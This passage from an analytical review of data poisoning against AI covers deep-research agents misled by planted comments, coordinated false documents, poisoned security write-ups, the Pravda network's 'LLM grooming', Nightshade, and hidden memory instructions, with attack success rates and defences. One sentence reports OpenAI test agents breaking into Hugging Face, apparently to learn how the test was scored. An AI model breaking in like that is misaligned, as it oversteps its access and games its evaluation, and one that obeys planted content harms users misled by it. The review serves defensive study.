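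Zero successes in 150 runs is a strong result, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 2%. More importantly, the researchers did not revise their datasets to pass the audit, so NIST's warning about new defences that nobody has yet tried to break applies here. An attacker could remove crude anomalies such as impossible values, and could easily inflate download counts. Agreement with independent datasets would be harder to fake, because the attacker would have to plant several datasets or avoid contradicting the real ones.

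That comparison was also the best predictor of a high-risk rating in the audit. However, the agents both scored the separate checks and gave the overall rating, so this mainly shows which checks they relied on. Leaving out one check at a time would be a better test of which are necessary.

### Pages that many questions lead to

A deep-research agent breaks a question into many web searches and writes a long report from what it finds. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, first released in May, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found that differently worded questions on a subject often lead to the same few public pages, including some that anybody can edit or comment on. An attacker could therefore target these agents even without being able to predict their exact searches.

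The researchers put 176 questions in 11 topic groups to three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Between 17% and 23% of the retrieved pages came from sites where users write the content. In at least ten of the groups, each system retrieved one or more of these pages for several questions.

Zhang and colleagues say that a program could find such pages using only a search engine. Their own test was easier because they picked pages from records of the agents' searches. An outsider could get such records by running an open system, but not from a company's servers. Records from one system are also an imperfect guide to another. STORM and Co-STORM used the same search service, but only 37 of the 181 user-written pages that recurred in either system recurred in both.

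The researchers did not post anything online. They added about 13 words recommending an invented product or service to the search result for one page per topic, and then checked whether the agent's report named it. The chance of success is the product of two others:

P(named) = P(page returned) × P(named, if returned)

| System | Page returned | Named, if returned | Named, all runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
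| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The paper's abstract presents 38% to 51% as a share of all reports, but this range, from the middle column of results, excludes runs where the page never came up. The overall rate is 22% to 37%. When the agents read whole discussion threads with the planted text at the end, they named the product in 18% to 31% of all runs, even though the researchers had altered three pages per topic. In a separate test with 460 questions about medical supplements, Co-STORM recommended a nonexistent compound 10% of the time.

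These rates also show that automated tuning would take many runs. An agent may search differently each time, so one success or failure is weak evidence of how well a draft works. An attacker would need about 350 runs of each draft to have an 80% chance of telling one that works 30% of the time from one that works 40% of the time. That many runs would be practical on a private copy of a website, but slow and conspicuous on a live one.

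All three systems wrote their reports with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so the results may not carry over to newer models. The researchers did not test how long a search engine takes to pick up a new comment, or whether moderators would delete it first. They also did not attack commercial systems, but they counted the sources those systems cited. User-written pages made up 12.1% of citations in Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% in OpenAI's version.

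### Filtering what an agent reads

Zhang and colleagues examined three kinds of defence. The first, ignoring sites with user-written content, stops the attack through those sites. They say this makes reports worse, but the average quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They argue that the score doesn't reflect the loss of first-hand experience. That is plausible, but it leaves unknown how much worse the reports become.

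The second was to filter what the agent reads. Perplexity filters flag unnatural text, but the planted text was more fluent than genuine comments, so such a filter would tend to delete the genuine ones. A language model could instead screen each search result. The researchers estimated that screening only user-written pages would require 7% to 11% more model calls, but they did not estimate how accurate the screening would be.

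The third was to look for signs of manipulation in the finished report. A poisoned report was more similar to the clean report on the same question than clean reports on different questions were to each other. But a shared question makes reports similar anyway, so comparing two clean reports on the same question would have been a fairer test.

Filtering pages individually may also miss how they affect what the agent does next. In *FORGE*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted sets of false documents that supported one another. A language model drafted the documents under human supervision, and the tests ran offline. With five documents per question, about 26% of the claims in the final reports matched the false story, after weighting for how strongly each kind of claim might influence a reader.

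Pan and colleagues swapped research plans between runs and found that the false documents did much of their harm by changing which questions the agent went on to ask. When an agent followed a plan made after exposure to one false document, the score was 14.1% whether one or five were available during its later searches. When it followed a plan made after exposure to five, the score rose to 22.8%, even with only one available later.

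The researchers' defence reminds the agent of the user's original question whenever it plans another step. On ten questions, it cut the poisoning score from 38.5% to 18.3% and improved the quality of the reports. An attacker could adapt by writing documents that stay close to the original question.

### When an agent has evidence to the contrary

*Poisoned Playbooks* (Park, Choi and Nam, June 2026) studied what makes a model reject a planted claim. Its agents look for security flaws in software and consult public write-ups by specialists. The researchers added write-ups containing a false technical claim that would lead an agent to overlook a real flaw or pursue the wrong approach. Each added write-up took 30 to 60 minutes of human work.

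In tests on 11 practice challenges, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected some claims that the older Opus 4 had accepted, but both models accepted others. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to the available evidence. Agents rejected a claim once they had examined program code that contradicted it. If the code didn't show whether a claim was true, the newer model could sometimes reject it based on what it had learned in training. Claims about how an outside component behaves while running were the most successful, because neither the code nor the model's knowledge contradicted them.

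Tests on eleven real software flaws showed a similar pattern. Opus 4.6 rejected false claims about three well-documented flaws but accepted false claims about seven that became public after its training data ended. It rejected the false claim about an eighth recent flaw, in the database Redis, although an earlier model had accepted that claim. These results fit the explanation, but they are not an independent test of it, because the researchers categorized claims partly by whether models accepted them.

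The amount of competing material also matters. In some tests the researchers removed correct write-ups so that only the false one remained, and GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each accepted all nine claims they received. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that almost nobody searches for hot-dog-eating journalists, so Germain's page also had little competition. His success is weak evidence that one page could change answers about a well-covered subject.

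Contrary evidence helps only if the agent looks for it and judges it properly. None of the security agents tried to check the exact version of a component or test its behaviour. When Park and colleagues told the model to separate claims it could verify from those it could not, acceptance fell from 100% to about zero on five challenges where the model could rely on the program code instead. Retrieving several write-ups also helped, but only when a correct one existed, and a newly discovered flaw may not have one yet.

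### No change to the model's weights

None of these experiments trained a model on the planted material, so the model's weights stayed the same. Removing a false dataset or comment would protect the next run, unless the agent had saved the claim in its memory. The success rates can't be compared with those for backdoors, because an agent that repeats a false claim from a page it has just read may be unaffected if the same page appears among trillions of training tokens.

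Poisoned material that agents look up could also end up in models' training data. Gyevnár and colleagues warn that AI companies may collect poisoned datasets for training, and the reports that misled agents write could enter the same collections. To show that this changes a model, researchers would have to train one version with the material and one without, then question both with their search tools switched off.

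## 2016 to December 2026: What has been seen outside research

No public case from outside research seems to include that comparison. The record consists of a few incidents and campaigns, and most provide evidence that somebody planted material but not that a model learned from it. AI also plays a smaller part in these cases than in the experiments.

### Tay and Gmail

In March 2016, Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, where anyone could talk to it. In less than a day it was posting praise of Hitler. CNN (2016) reported that Tay picked up new language from its conversations, so hostile users may have taught it to write some of its offensive posts. But users could also tell it to "repeat after me", and it would post whatever they wrote without having to learn anything.

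In a statement preserved by the AI Incident Database, Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability in Tay. The Next Web (2016) noted that the company did not say what the vulnerability was. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many of the posts came from something Tay had learned. There is no sign that the users had help from AI.

The evidence about Gmail's spam filter is better because the attackers were clearly aiming at its training. The filter learns partly from users' reports that a message is or isn't spam. Bursztein (2018) wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of their own messages as "not spam". He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Ten years earlier, Mason had not seen spammers attack the training of filters.

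Bursztein does not say whether any of the four attempts changed the filter, or how the spammers produced their reports. To catch such attempts, he recommends that companies limit how much of the training data a small group of users supplies, compare each new classifier with the previous one on the same traffic, and hold back any classifier that fails on a fixed set of known examples. A company that does this can see a filter shift and look for the accounts responsible. Outsiders cannot, and they know about these four attempts only because someone on the defending side wrote about them.

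### Who runs the Pravda network, and why

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. It is separate from the older site Pravda.ru. Viginum, a French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). Unlike most suspected poisoning cases, this one has a named operator.

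The network's purpose is harder to establish. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the sites publish at least 3.6 million articles a year, yet one of the English-language sites had only about 955 visitors a month. The group concluded that the articles were probably meant for machines and called the tactic "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model). In *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the group's researchers wrote only of a "potential intent" to make chatbots repeat propaganda.

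There is some direct evidence that Russian propagandists have this aim. In January 2025, John Mark Dougan, an American who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a meeting there that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". The Pravda sites have spread some of his stories, but that doesn't show that he speaks for the network.

Leaked plans from the Social Design Agency, a Russian organisation under Western sanctions, are more specific. In *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies*, Lautman relays Bloomberg's reporting that the plans included reference websites built for scraping into AI datasets, and monthly quotas for influencing AI systems. This account is second-hand and concerns a different operation. The plans also show only what the agency wanted to do, or what it told its funders it could do.

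The network's sites copy and translate articles automatically, which is mass production in the sense of section 1. Viginum found that the operators also use search engine optimisation to push their pages up the search results, which could count as choosing and tuning for a search engine. No public investigation seems to show the operators testing articles on a language model or disguising them from a developer's filters.

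### Whether the articles reach a model's training

The best evidence on this comes from *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit of Common Crawl by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab. By November 2025, the archive held roughly 40,000 pages from the English-language Pravda site, up from 37 a year earlier. The site gives crawlers a full directory of its pages, which makes them easy to collect.

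Each release of Common Crawl contains about 2 billion pages, so all 40,000 pages would make up only 0.002% of a single release. They could still be a large share of the archive's pages on an obscure claim. DFRLab's conclusion that training data "has already been compromised" goes further than the audit shows, because developers filter Common Crawl before training on it and may have removed these pages.

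DFRLab also tried to find out whether a model had learned propaganda. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large public model from Meta that had not been through post-training, the opening of a known article and checked whether it could continue word for word. They could not run this test for Pravda, because the model's data end in December 2023 and the network published most of its articles later. They tried other sources instead:

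| Source | Presence in Common Crawl | Result with Llama |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An article by the Russian state broadcaster RT on supposed US biolabs in Ukraine | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Reproduced almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, part of a Russian operation called Doppelgänger | Nearly 10,000 pages | Not reproduced |
| Ordinary pages of Glassbridge, a group of Chinese PR firms | Pages without their article text | Not reproduced |
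| A Chinese state broadcaster's press release on a Glassbridge site | Readable text | Reproduced almost word for word |

The first row shows that state propaganda has entered a large model's parameters. It doesn't show poisoning, because RT wrote the article for human readers, and a model can memorise a text without repeating its claims when asked about biolabs. In the second row, nearly 10,000 archived pages left no trace that this test could find, so a count of archived pages isn't reliable evidence of their effect on a model. The Glassbridge pages failed because they load their text with a script that Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run.

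DFRLab also cites Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 documents. But the attack in that study made models produce gibberish, which nothing else in the training data contradicted, so the figure is little help in estimating how many news articles would change a model's answers about Ukraine.

Wikipedia is another possible route. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports 1,907 links to Pravda sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. A link does not put the linked article's text into Wikipedia, but an editor may have added a claim based on the article.

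At least one developer has acted on the risk. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the team behind a multilingual model removed Pravda sites and other domains under EU sanctions from its training data. The team believes it was the first to filter state propaganda in this way, though other companies may do so without disclosing it.

### What the chatbots cite

Most of the alarm about Pravda comes from audits of chatbots' answers. In early 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It asked each chatbot about each claim in three ways: with a neutral question, with a question that assumed the claim was true, and as someone trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.6% repeated the claim, 48.2% debunked it and 18.2% did neither.

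The audit doesn't establish that chatbots depend on Pravda as much as those figures suggest. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation even if it added a caveat, and a third of the questions were attempts to get a false answer. About 151 answers repeated a false claim, but only 56 answers linked to Pravda articles, so at least 95 of the false answers had no such link. Some of these came from two chatbots that never cite sources. But the network mostly copies other outlets, so a chatbot could have found the same claim elsewhere.

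In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise in April 2025 and got a very different result. They put 13 questions to four chatbots, four times from each of two cities, for a total of 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) linked to Pravda, and four of those used the link to support the false claim.

The researchers attribute these links to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. Five of their questions came from NewsGuard and produced 14 links in 160 answers. Another five, written to match obscure details in Pravda articles, produced 20 in 160. The remaining three concerned well-known falsehoods that the mainstream press had debunked, and none of those 96 answers linked to Pravda. The pattern is clear, but it rests on 13 questions asked repeatedly, so the 416 answers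 are weaker evidence than answers to 416 different questions would be.

Later audits used other questions and often looked at other Russian sources. In *Talking points*, an investigation for the think tank ISD, Maristany de las Casas (2025) tested four chatbots in five languages. The German broadcaster NDR ran a small test as part of an analysis of the German Pravda site, which has published over 800,000 articles in three years, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.

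In July 2026, the British think tank Demos asked five models about claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded by the late Wagner leader Yevgeny Prigozhin. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports the results, and the Ukrainian site InternetUA gave the sample size. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (GDI, 2026) covers Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects chosen because they were data voids. The largest audit, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), was done for a NATO-accredited centre in Riga and covers four AI search assistants during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election.

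| Audit | Answers | Measure | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NewsGuard | 450 | Repeats a false claim, with or without a caveat | 33.6% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 416 | Supports a false claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas | 300 | Cites a Russian state-attributed source | 18%, with two Pravda links in all |
| NDR, in Centrum.cz | 30 | Cites Pravda | 2 answers |
| Demos, in Nilsson-Julien | About 3,000 | Treats the fake group's claims as legitimate or endorses them | 16.6% |
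| GDI | 128 per model | Repeats contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites | 70% and 71% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | 18,263 | Cites a source that a hostile state owns or influences | 34.6% in Russian, 9.8% in English, 4.0% in Latvian |

The results range from 4% to 71%, probably mostly because the studies used different questions and measures. GDI's figures are high because its researchers looked for the weakest spots, so they don't measure ordinary use. In the ISD audit, the share of answers citing Russian state sources rose from 11% for neutral questions to 24% for questions that demanded support for a pro-Russian view. Models are also replaced quickly, and OpenAI told Euronews that the model Demos tested had been retired and was never the one in ChatGPT.

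### Seeding or scarcity

The two explanations can both be true, though they are often presented as rivals. Seeding would explain why somebody published the articles, and scarcity would explain why a chatbot picked them up. A new falsehood always starts in a data void, because nobody has had time to debunk it.

Alyukov and colleagues considered this possibility and argue that a campaign designed to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas Pravda translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not the Western press has covered it. This is good evidence against careful targeting but weaker evidence against seeding itself, because a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids without aiming at them.

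Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues also favour a retrieval-based explanation. Citations of hostile-state sources did not increase before the election, and they depended heavily on the language of the question. This pattern fits a search tool with few good Russian-language pages to choose from, but it also fits a network that had published steadily for years and did not need to publish more before the election.

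None of these audits can show that Pravda changed a model's parameters. A chatbot that links to an article has usually just looked it up, and blocking the site would stop that. NewsGuard's report begins with "retrieved data" and later describes the saturation of training data, as if evidence of retrieval were also evidence of an effect on training data. The public record shows that chatbots sometimes cite the network, mostly on obscure subjects. The network may well have been built with AI in mind, but it is unknown whether it has poisoned any model's training.

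### Poisoning as protest

Artists have a clearer motive and don't hide it. In January 2024, a team at the University of Chicago released Nightshade, a free program for people who don't want AI companies to train on their pictures. It alters a picture slightly so that a model trained on it learns to confuse the subject with something else. As in feature collision, an algorithm tunes the changes and keeps them hard to notice. The artist only decides which pictures to alter and where to post them.

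In the Nightshade team's tests, fewer than 100 altered pictures were enough to spoil the pictures of one subject made by Stable Diffusion XL, a public image generator. The researchers put the altered pictures into the training data themselves. VentureBeat reported about 250,000 downloads of Nightshade in its first five days, but that figure doesn't measure how many altered pictures people posted or how many of those reached a model. No developer seems to have confirmed that Nightshade damaged a commercial system. A developer that noticed damage could go back to an earlier version of its model or leave recent pictures out of the training data.

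Poison Fountain, which The Register reported on in January 2026, is aimed at text and code. Its anonymous organisers, who describe themselves as AI industry insiders, ask website owners to steer AI crawlers towards faulty data. Their declared intent makes this a real attempt at data poisoning, but its effect is unknown. Crawler visits would show that somebody collected the data but would not show whether it got through the filters, and because the campaign is public, developers have a chance to block it.

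### Companies that want a recommendation

Businesses also try to influence AI answers. Firms in an industry known as generative engine optimisation now create web content for language models to find, or edit what is already on sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia. Carl Miller, who worked on the Demos study, told Euronews that he was not accusing these firms of working for states, but that states could easily use their methods.

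Some companies go further and try to change what an assistant remembers. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported finding more than 50 different instructions from 31 companies, hidden in buttons that offered to summarise a web page with AI. The instructions told the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. If an assistant complies, the planted preference can affect later conversations on other subjects, which a poisoned search result normally can't. The model's parameters don't change, and the user can remove the preference by deleting the memory.

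Microsoft, which sells both an assistant and security products, counted attempts. Its figures don't measure how many assistants saved the instruction or changed a recommendation because of it. They also aren't evidence of automated tuning, since a person could write such an instruction in a minute.

### What threat reports add

Public threat reporting mostly describes AI as a tool for producing propaganda. OpenAI blocked accounts linked to the Russian network Rybar that had used ChatGPT to write material for influence campaigns, according to InternetUA. The EU's diplomatic service found AI support in 27% of foreign information manipulation cases in 2025, Centrum.cz reports. Neither report concerns poisoned training data. No company or government agency seems to have publicly confirmed that an attacker used AI to tune poisoned data and that a deployed model learned from it.

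In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a major host of models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. That explanation does not involve altering datasets, but it does not rule out that some were altered.

There are also no figures for how often poisoning happens. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that people in the EU receive at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine each month. The group multiplied survey results, population figures and search statistics to get this number, so an error in any of them affects the total. The estimate covers exposure from any cause, so it can't be used to count attacks.

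### How much the silence is worth

The short list of confirmed cases offers little reassurance, because there are good reasons to doubt that successful attacks usually become public. A backdoor does nothing noticeable until its trigger appears. Most companies keep their training data private, so outsiders can't search it for poison, and a company that finds some has little to gain from announcing it.

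An empty public record is strong evidence against successful attacks only if such attacks are likely to become public, and nobody knows how likely that is. Suppose, as an invented example, that ten attacks have succeeded. If each had a 5% chance of becoming public, the chance that the public had heard of none would be 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%, so an empty record would be weak evidence against ten successes. If each had a 50% chance, the chance of hearing of none would be only about 0.1%, and an empty record would be strong evidence that ten attacks had not succeeded.

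The record would also be empty if there had been no attacks, so this uncertainty is not evidence that hidden attacks are common. The claim that poisoned models are already in wide use needs evidence beyond experiments showing that an attack is easy.

A convincing case would need to contain most of the following:

- dated copies of the planted material, with evidence of who published it and why
- records from the developer showing that the material passed the filters and went into a particular training run
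- tests in which the model shows the intended behaviour with web search and saved memories switched off
- a comparison with a model that did not train on the material
- some detail that appears only in the planted material, so that the model could not have learned it elsewhere

The comparison is the most expensive item, and a company is unlikely to retrain a frontier model to settle one suspicion. It could instead compare two smaller models, or check whether the behaviour first appeared in the version trained after the planting. For Pravda, outsiders could repeat DFRLab's word-for-word test on a large public model with more recent training data, but only the developer can supply the training records.

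A claim that AI ran the attack needs separate evidence. A large volume of fluent text shows at most that a language model wrote it. To show that a program chose the sites, tuned the samples or disguised them, investigators would need its logs or code, or a series of drafts that changed as it received feedback.
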